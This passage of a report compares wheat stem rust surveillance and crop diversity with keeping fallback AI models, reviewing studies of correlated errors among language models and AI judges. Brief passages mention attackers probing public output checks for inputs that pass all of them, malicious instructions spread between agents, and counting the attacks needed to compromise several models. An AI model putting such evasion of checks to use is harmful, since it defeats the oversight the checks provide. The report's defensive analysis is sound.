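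For the forecast, one model estimates how many spores infected fields will release. A second, adapted from the UK Met Office's model of airborne particles, estimates where the wind will deposit the spores that sunlight doesn't kill. A third estimates whether temperature and moisture there will allow infection. The resulting maps divide the country into cells of about 11 by 16 kilometers. Experts compare the maps with the field surveys and send advice through government offices to extension agents, who pass it on to farmers.

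*Pathways to wheat self-sufficiency in Africa* estimates that farmers can get up to three weeks' warning, one week from the forecast and two more while the disease develops. Forecasters do not need to wait for race tests, because farmers can spray against any race. The tests matter more for choosing the next season's seed.

### Evaluations of Ethiopia's warning system

Euler and colleagues interviewed farmers by phone three times during the 2022/23 season and analyzed answers from 520 of them. Of these, 73 percent had received information about rust, nearly always through extension officers. About 90 percent of fungicide users said the information helped them decide when to spray and how much to use. Each additional time a farmer received information was associated with a 9 to 11 percent higher rate of spraying in any given week.

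This is evidence that farmers changed their behavior, but it does not show that the warnings saved grain. The researchers did not assign warnings at random, so farmers who received more of them may already have been more willing to spray. Access and past experience also seem to matter. In the Amhara districts, 78 percent of farmers received information but only 36 percent used fungicide, while in the Oromia districts the figures were 67 and 99 percent.

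The link between particular forecasts and spraying was weaker. Higher predicted spore counts for yellow rust were associated with earlier spraying over the whole season, but with later spraying during the growth stages when treatment matters most. About 23 percent of sprays came before those stages. Stem rust forecasts had no significant association with timing. Rust pressure was moderate that year, so the study could not test how farmers respond to a major alarm.

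An earlier evaluation, *Wheat rust early warning and advisory system in Ethiopia*, found strong indications of a benefit but could not fully separate it from the effects of other rust control. Because of the system, Ethiopia now keeps reserve stocks of fungicide, and its national bank has a special desk for fungicide imports. These measures may matter as much as the forecasts, since a warning is of little use to a farmer who cannot buy fungicide.

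### New outbreaks in Europe and South Asia

Stem rust had been insignificant in Europe for more than 60 years when it returned in 2013, with a regional epidemic in Germany. The same year, researchers found one infected plant in southern England, the first British case in 58 years. *Potential for re-emergence of wheat stem rust in the United Kingdom* reports that the fungus belonged to the Digalu race. According to *Climate change will influence disease resistance breeding in wheat in Northwestern Europe*, a larger outbreak in Sicily in 2016 affected about 20,000 to 30,000 hectares of durum wheat, and epidemics in western Siberia and Kazakhstan in 2015 and 2016 covered more than a million hectares and reduced yields by 20 to 30 percent.

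Ug99 did not cause these outbreaks. Patpour and colleagues found races in Spain and Siberia that can overcome *Sr31*, but these arose independently of Ug99. The Spanish races came from places near barberry, the shrub on which stem rust reproduces sexually. Several European countries once removed barberry to control the disease, but the rules against planting it lapsed in the 1990s. A map of Ug99 alone would therefore omit much of the danger to Europe.

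The first confirmed Ug99 in South Asia was found in Nepal. It was the race TTKTT, and its spores had probably blown in from East Africa. Surveyors sampled rusted wheat in the mountain district of Dolakha in November 2023, and the Danish laboratory had the samples by November 25. Its report, Patpour, Justesen and Hovmøller (2024), *First report of Ug99 Wheat Stem Rust (Puccinia graminis f. sp. tritici)*, followed about four months later, on March 28, 2024. Nepalese scientists had already discussed the results by then.

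Farmers had grown the wheat as off-season fodder and removed it by December, before the report appeared. They then planted crops that stem rust cannot infect, such as potatoes. Surveillance found Ug99 while it was still rare, but ordinary farming was at least partly responsible for stopping it. Nepal has since adopted the MARPLE test for stem rust. In July 2024 scientists there used it to identify a second newly arrived strain, from the same broad genetic group as the Digalu race.

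### Whether the program prevented a global epidemic

In 2012 the BGRI estimated that about 85 percent of wheat in production was still vulnerable to Ug99 and its variants, and one of its leaders considered spread to Pakistan, India and China the biggest threat (Taipei Times (2012)). With so much wheat still susceptible, it is hard to credit new varieties with the absence of a global epidemic during Ug99's first 14 years. Weather, distance and chance must have protected much of the crop.

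Resistant varieties may have helped more after 2012. *First Report of Ug99 Wheat Stem Rust Caused by Puccinia graminis* lists their release in South Asia before Ug99 arrived among the BGRI's successes. But India also had very little stem rust of any kind from 2016 to 2022, partly because the weather did not suit it. Schiek, Petsakos and colleagues (2026), in *The potential impact of wheat stem rust on global agricultural supply, demand, and food security*, found that experts still disagreed. One was confident that stem rust posed no major threat to South Asia in the near future, while another pointed to models in which the wind carries spores there from Yemen.

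Estimates of the possible damage differ widely. Schiek and colleagues cite an estimate that the lost calories could feed 200 million to 1.4 billion people a year. Philip Pardey and colleagues considered this implausible because it implied annual losses of $8.7 billion to $61.2 billion. They estimated a loss of 6 million tons of wheat, worth about $1.3 billion. That is less than 1 percent of the world's harvest, but preventing it would still be a large return on a program that costs far less. They assumed that outbreaks in different regions were independent, which would understate the risk of several bad harvests at once.

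Most likely, the program reduced losses in East Africa and lowered the risk elsewhere, but the forecast of a worldwide Ug99 epidemic was too confident. The broader warning about stem rust was sound, because the disease returned to Ethiopia, Europe and Siberia, mostly through races other than Ug99.

### Aid cuts

Much of this surveillance depends on foreign aid. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) spent about $150 million a year on agricultural science until the Trump administration dismantled the agency in 2025. Of the 17 university laboratories it supported, all but a cereals laboratory in Kansas were ordered to stop work, according to Pulitzer Center's *For the World's Food Supply, Federal Funding Cuts Have Long-Term Impacts* (2026). The laboratory led by Penn State University, which had helped fund the stem rust version of MARPLE, was among those ordered to stop.

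CIMMYT lost about 40 percent of its budget as the United States and other donors withdrew (Pulitzer Center's *America's Retreat From Agricultural Science*, 2026). The United States accounted for $60 million of the shortfall. CIMMYT's director, Bram Govaerts, warned that the lack of funds could cripple disease surveillance (Agro & Food Processing's *As US Pulls Back, CIMMYT Urges India to Lead Global Food Security*).

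Some US funding has returned. In November 2025 the State Department promised CIMMYT $32 million from a fund for countering Chinese influence, and in February 2026 CIMMYT (2026) announced a US award of $40 million. The award covers disease surveillance, breeding, gene banks and digital tools, but CIMMYT did not say how much would go to each. In Europe, the RustWatch network asked growers and advisers to report wheat rusts through a phone app from March to June 2026, according to Aarhus University's *Wheat vulnerability to yellow rust in Europe in 2026*. An app can add many observers cheaply, but laboratories still have to identify the rust races.

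## What crop diversity suggests for keeping fallback AI models

Organizations that want the strongest AI model often choose the same one, just as farmers who read the same trial results plant the same wheat. An outage, a flaw, an attack or a withdrawal can then affect all of them at once. In June 2026, for example, the US government pulled Claude Fable 5, a leading Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026). To keep working through such an event, a user needs a fallback model that is ready to take over from the usual one.

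If the main model is down or withdrawn, the fallback needs to come from a different supplier, but it doesn't need to avoid the main model's mistakes. If the main model has a flaw, the fallback has to get right what the main model gets wrong.

Each crop method has a rough counterpart for AI models. Some already exist, while others are extrapolations from agriculture that nobody seems to have tested.

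| Crop method | Arrangement of AI models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Multiline | Interchangeable models behind one interface | In commercial use |
| Mixture | Tasks divided among models | In commercial use |
| Mosaic | Different models in different institutions | Simulated; planned assignment is an extrapolation |
| Pyramid | Several checks on one output | In use and tested |
| Gene bank | Stored models, with the software and staff to run them | Anthropic has promised to store its models; the rest is an extrapolation |
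| Surveillance | Shared incident reports | Some laws require reports; a shared test set for flaws is an extrapolation |

### Evidence that different models fail alike

All these arrangements work better if the models fail on different tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one of them, HELM, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Chance alone would give 33 percent, because each question had three wrong options. Among 349 models on the other leaderboard, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

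In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models are after removing the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. In its simplest form, the score is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by 1 minus the expected agreement. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions, so 82 percent agreement scores 0 and 91 percent scores 0.5. The full version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities the models assign to each option. Across 130 models, mistakes became more similar as capability increased, even between models from different developers.

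Several studies from 2026 express this overlap as an effective number of models. If the errors of *n* models have an average correlation of *r*, the models provide as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to AI judges, which are models that decide which of two answers is better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026) also studied judges. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used rough numerical estimates.

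| Study | Models compared | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | ten judges built from five small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT, Claude and Grok as judges | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge set-ups | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | nine judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 estimates from different small models | 0.59 | 1.65 |

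By this formula, the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many models a user adds. At a correlation of 0.56, the limit is 1.8.

The figures depend on how researchers define chance agreement. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that conclusions about excess agreement can change drastically with the baseline, the models and the questions. Hard questions, for example, could make any group of models fail together. But when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among leading models barely changed on one dataset and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Some overlap therefore seems real, and it may not disappear without deliberate effort. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that standard training often fails to produce diverse models even when diversity is possible.

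### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers met the same problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. The method's predicted reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

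Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar signals showed a missile that an interceptor should stop. The students were told not to discuss the task with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently, and on two tests eight programs failed.

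About half the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and the computer's rounding made the results wrong in borderline cases. The same faults appeared at different universities, so using programmers from different places had not prevented them.

The experiment used one small task and mostly inexperienced programmers. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that the method may be less reliable than suggested by calculations that assume the versions fail independently, not that it never works.

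In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Many of these programs had calculated the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

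Letting three programs vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the 387 came from one poor program that failed 10,469 times, so voting was especially good at overriding an outlier. It could not correct a fault that two of the three programs shared, and the worst group of three failed 419 times.

### Counting base models instead of products

Product names are a poor guide to whether models will fail together, because a developer can take a published model, train it further and release it under a new name. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it inherits another model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found 146 derivatives of one IBM model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

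Suppose the hospitals in a region use six AI products, with shares of 30, 20, 20, 10, 10 and 10 percent. The effective number of products, calculated as for wheat varieties, is 5. Then suppose the three largest products and one of the small ones use the same base model, and the other two each have their own. The base models have shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent, and their effective number is only about 1.5.

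This calculation simplifies by treating products with the same base as identical and products with different bases as unrelated. *SynthAVE* measured an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Weighting each pair of products by these correlations gives an effective number of about 1.8. *Hidden Clones* (2026) shows that when models vote, a large family whose members nearly always err together adds only about one effective vote.

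Finding the base model is easiest for open models. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) reconstructs family trees from tags and other fields in 2.56 million Hugging Face records. Companies often do not say what their commercial products are built on. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between a Google model and one sold by the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong.

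Models can also share weaknesses without sharing weights, for example through distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) took eight models from five developers and counted the distinct attacks needed to compromise all of them. The average fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after they trained the models on answers from one teacher model. A family tree based on inherited weights would still show eight separate models, much as the pedigrees of US corn hybrids in 1970 did not show the cytoplasm they shared.

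### Interchangeable models and divided tasks

A company can create the AI counterpart of a multiline by sending requests through an interface that accepts the same format for many models. It can then replace a failed model as a breeder replaces a failed line. OpenRouter sells this kind of access. If the interface fails, however, the company loses access to every model behind it. Models may also respond differently to the same request, so instructions refined for one model may work badly with another.

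Unlike the breeders of a multiline, AI developers have no way to give otherwise identical models different weaknesses. Several copies of one model provide little protection against a flaw, since *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that errors in repeated answers from the same model are almost perfectly correlated. Fallback models are useful when they share an interface but otherwise differ as much as possible.

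A company can also divide its tasks among several models at once, as a farmer mixes varieties, and many do so to save money or get better answers. Chen (2026) tested this approach in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and found that all 67 models, from 21 developers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 percent), so a system that picks one of their answers could have scored at most 94.8 percent. A statistical model based on the correlation between each pair of models had predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3 percent of the problems. Users who look only at pairwise correlations may therefore underestimate the chance that all their fallbacks will fail together.

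Choosing the right model for each task is also difficult. On a broader set of questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3 percent, while a perfect choice of model for every question would have scored 96.7 percent. Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing, and none achieved more than 9 percent of that possible gain. One of them, a language model, sent every question to the best single model.

Dividing tasks among models can still limit the damage from a flaw that only one of them has. If four unrelated models each handle a quarter of the work, such a flaw affects only a quarter of it. Mixing varieties in a barley field has a benefit that compounds with every cycle of infection, but dividing tasks does not, because most AI flaws do not spread from one model to another. A malicious instruction that AI agents pass to one another in messages could be an exception.

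### Different models in different institutions

In a mosaic, different banks or employers use different models. Kim and colleagues simulated this with real résumés, assuming that each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers all used the same model and offered the same kind of job, 75 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20 percent got none. With fully independent rankings, the figure would be 0.3 percent. The mosaic therefore removed most of the overlap in rejections, but left much more than independent rankings would.

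It is less clear whether this overlap harms applicants as a group. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whichever models employers use. They warn against using a quick analogy with agriculture to condemn shared algorithms. A single algorithm can make discrimination easier to find and correct, and combining several algorithms into one shared system may work at least as well as giving each institution its own. Their argument mainly concerns decisions such as hiring. It addresses the risk of an outage less well, because a shared system can fail for everyone at once.

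Financial regulators are more concerned with suppliers. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, listed dependence on a few AI suppliers as one of the main ways AI could threaten financial stability. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to keep a register of their technology contracts and to plan how they would leave suppliers that support critical functions. In November 2025, EU authorities chose the first 19 suppliers for direct oversight, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

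These rules help each firm prepare, but they don't require firms to choose different models. A bank has little reason to accept a weaker model to make the financial system more diverse. Regulators could start by asking firms which base models their products use. The American plan to assign oat resistance genes to different regions failed partly because nobody could enforce it. A financial regulator would have more authority, but assigning models could force some banks to use an inferior one.

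### Several checks on one output

The closest AI arrangement to a pyramid is a set of checks, any of which can block an output. If each of three checks missed 8 percent of bad outputs independently, about one bad output in 2,000 would pass all three. But if each also wrongly blocked 8 percent of good outputs, the three together would block 22 percent of them. Many systems therefore use a majority vote.

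Shared errors weaken both arrangements. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1 percent). If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about Colombian law. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

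Adding weaker models can make the errors more independent. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models had an average error correlation of 0.42 with leading models from other developers, but only 0.07 with small open models. Part of the low correlation may come from random guessing, because the small models averaged 66 percent where guessing would have scored 50, and errors made by guessing are unrelated to other models' errors. A mixed group of 11 judges scored 91.5 percent on that test, less than the 93.3 percent scored by three leading models alone. On a second dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed group scored higher, 71.3 percent to 68.0.

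Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. A check built on the same base model as the system it examines could therefore approve the errors that system tends to make.

All these error rates come from ordinary questions, while an attacker looks for questions where every check fails. Rust spores land where the wind carries them, but an attacker can study a system and practice on any public check. An organization could therefore keep at least one check private and vary which checks it uses, though this would not help against a weakness that all the checks share.

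### Preserved models

Anthropic has committed to something like a gene bank for its models. It will preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* dates the announcement to November 4, 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the commitment went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories.

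Storing a model costs much less than keeping it available. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives cost and complexity as the reasons for retiring older models. Haggstrom quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cost of offering models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number. Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process.

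Model weights don't die in storage as seed does, but running them later requires compatible software, suitable chips and people who know how to use both. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* suggested restarting old models from time to time, mainly for the models' own sake, and noted that reinstalling the software might be expensive. These restarts would also test whether a stored model still works, much as gene banks test whether seed still germinates.

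The commitment lasts only as long as Anthropic does, so it offers the least assurance if the company fails. A copy held by another institution, like the seed at Svalbard, would reduce that risk but give thieves another target. Storing a model also does not give outsiders the right to use it. A government that had withdrawn a model could forbid its return, and an old model would lack any safety improvements made since its retirement.

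### Shared incident reports

A user who discovers a flaw could warn others, as surveyors warn wheat growers about a new race of rust. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, and a California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents.

A shared set of test questions would show which models have a newly reported flaw, much as a set of wheat lines is used to identify rust races. Each report would also need to name the base model, because users of other products built on it may be at risk. If the questions focused on one famous failure, a model vulnerable to others could look safe, just as wheat tested only against Ug99 could look resistant but be susceptible to other races.

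Reports of problems with AI models provide less warning than rust surveys do, because rust takes weeks or months to travel, while a faulty update can reach every user the same day. Reports would be more useful against attackers who move from one organization to the next. Those attackers may also read public reports, so developers usually need time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes the details.

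### The cost of a weaker fallback

An open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, is an obvious fallback because users can run it on their own computers and the supplier cannot switch off copies they already have. On one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, three leading models averaged 92 percent and five small open-weight models averaged 66 percent. On their second dataset, the averages were 71 and 65 percent. Those open-weight models dated from 2024, and the best current ones are far stronger, trailing the leading models by some months. How much performance users lose by falling back therefore depends heavily on the task and on which open-weight model they have kept.

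Suppose the main model succeeds on 92 percent of tasks and the fallback on 66 percent. If the main model is unavailable for five days a year, using the fallback on those days lowers the year's average success rate by about 0.4 percentage points. Having no fallback would lower it by 1.3 points, and giving the weaker model half the work throughout the year would lower it by 13. A weak model is therefore usually more useful in reserve than in a permanent mixture. Crop growers cannot switch to a reserve variety in mid-season.

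Governments can restrict even an open-weight fallback. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US administration considered banning or limiting such models. *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that both companies opposed blanket bans. A user worried mainly about government action would need a fallback that the same decision is unlikely to cover.

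A fallback model also has to work when needed. It may lack access to the right files, or the user's instructions may suit only the main model. NL Times' *AI model retirement, trade bans expose fragility of centralized artificial intelligence* (2026), an article that features one company's app, describes professionals who lost months of tailored context when a platform retired a model or changed its terms. A team can find such problems early by regularly sending a small share of real tasks to the fallback. In the example above, sending 1 percent of tasks would lower average success by about 0.3 points. The team should also occasionally switch everything over for a few hours, since a small trial does not test whether the fallback can handle the full load.

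Users who rely on a commercial fallback may find that everyone else needs it too. Suppose three suppliers handle 60, 25 and 15 percent of all requests, and each could handle a fifth more than usual. If the largest fails, the other two can take over only 13 percent of its work. US seed companies faced a similar shortage of resistant corn seed in 1971. A user can reserve computing capacity, but if total capacity does not grow, this leaves less for everyone else.
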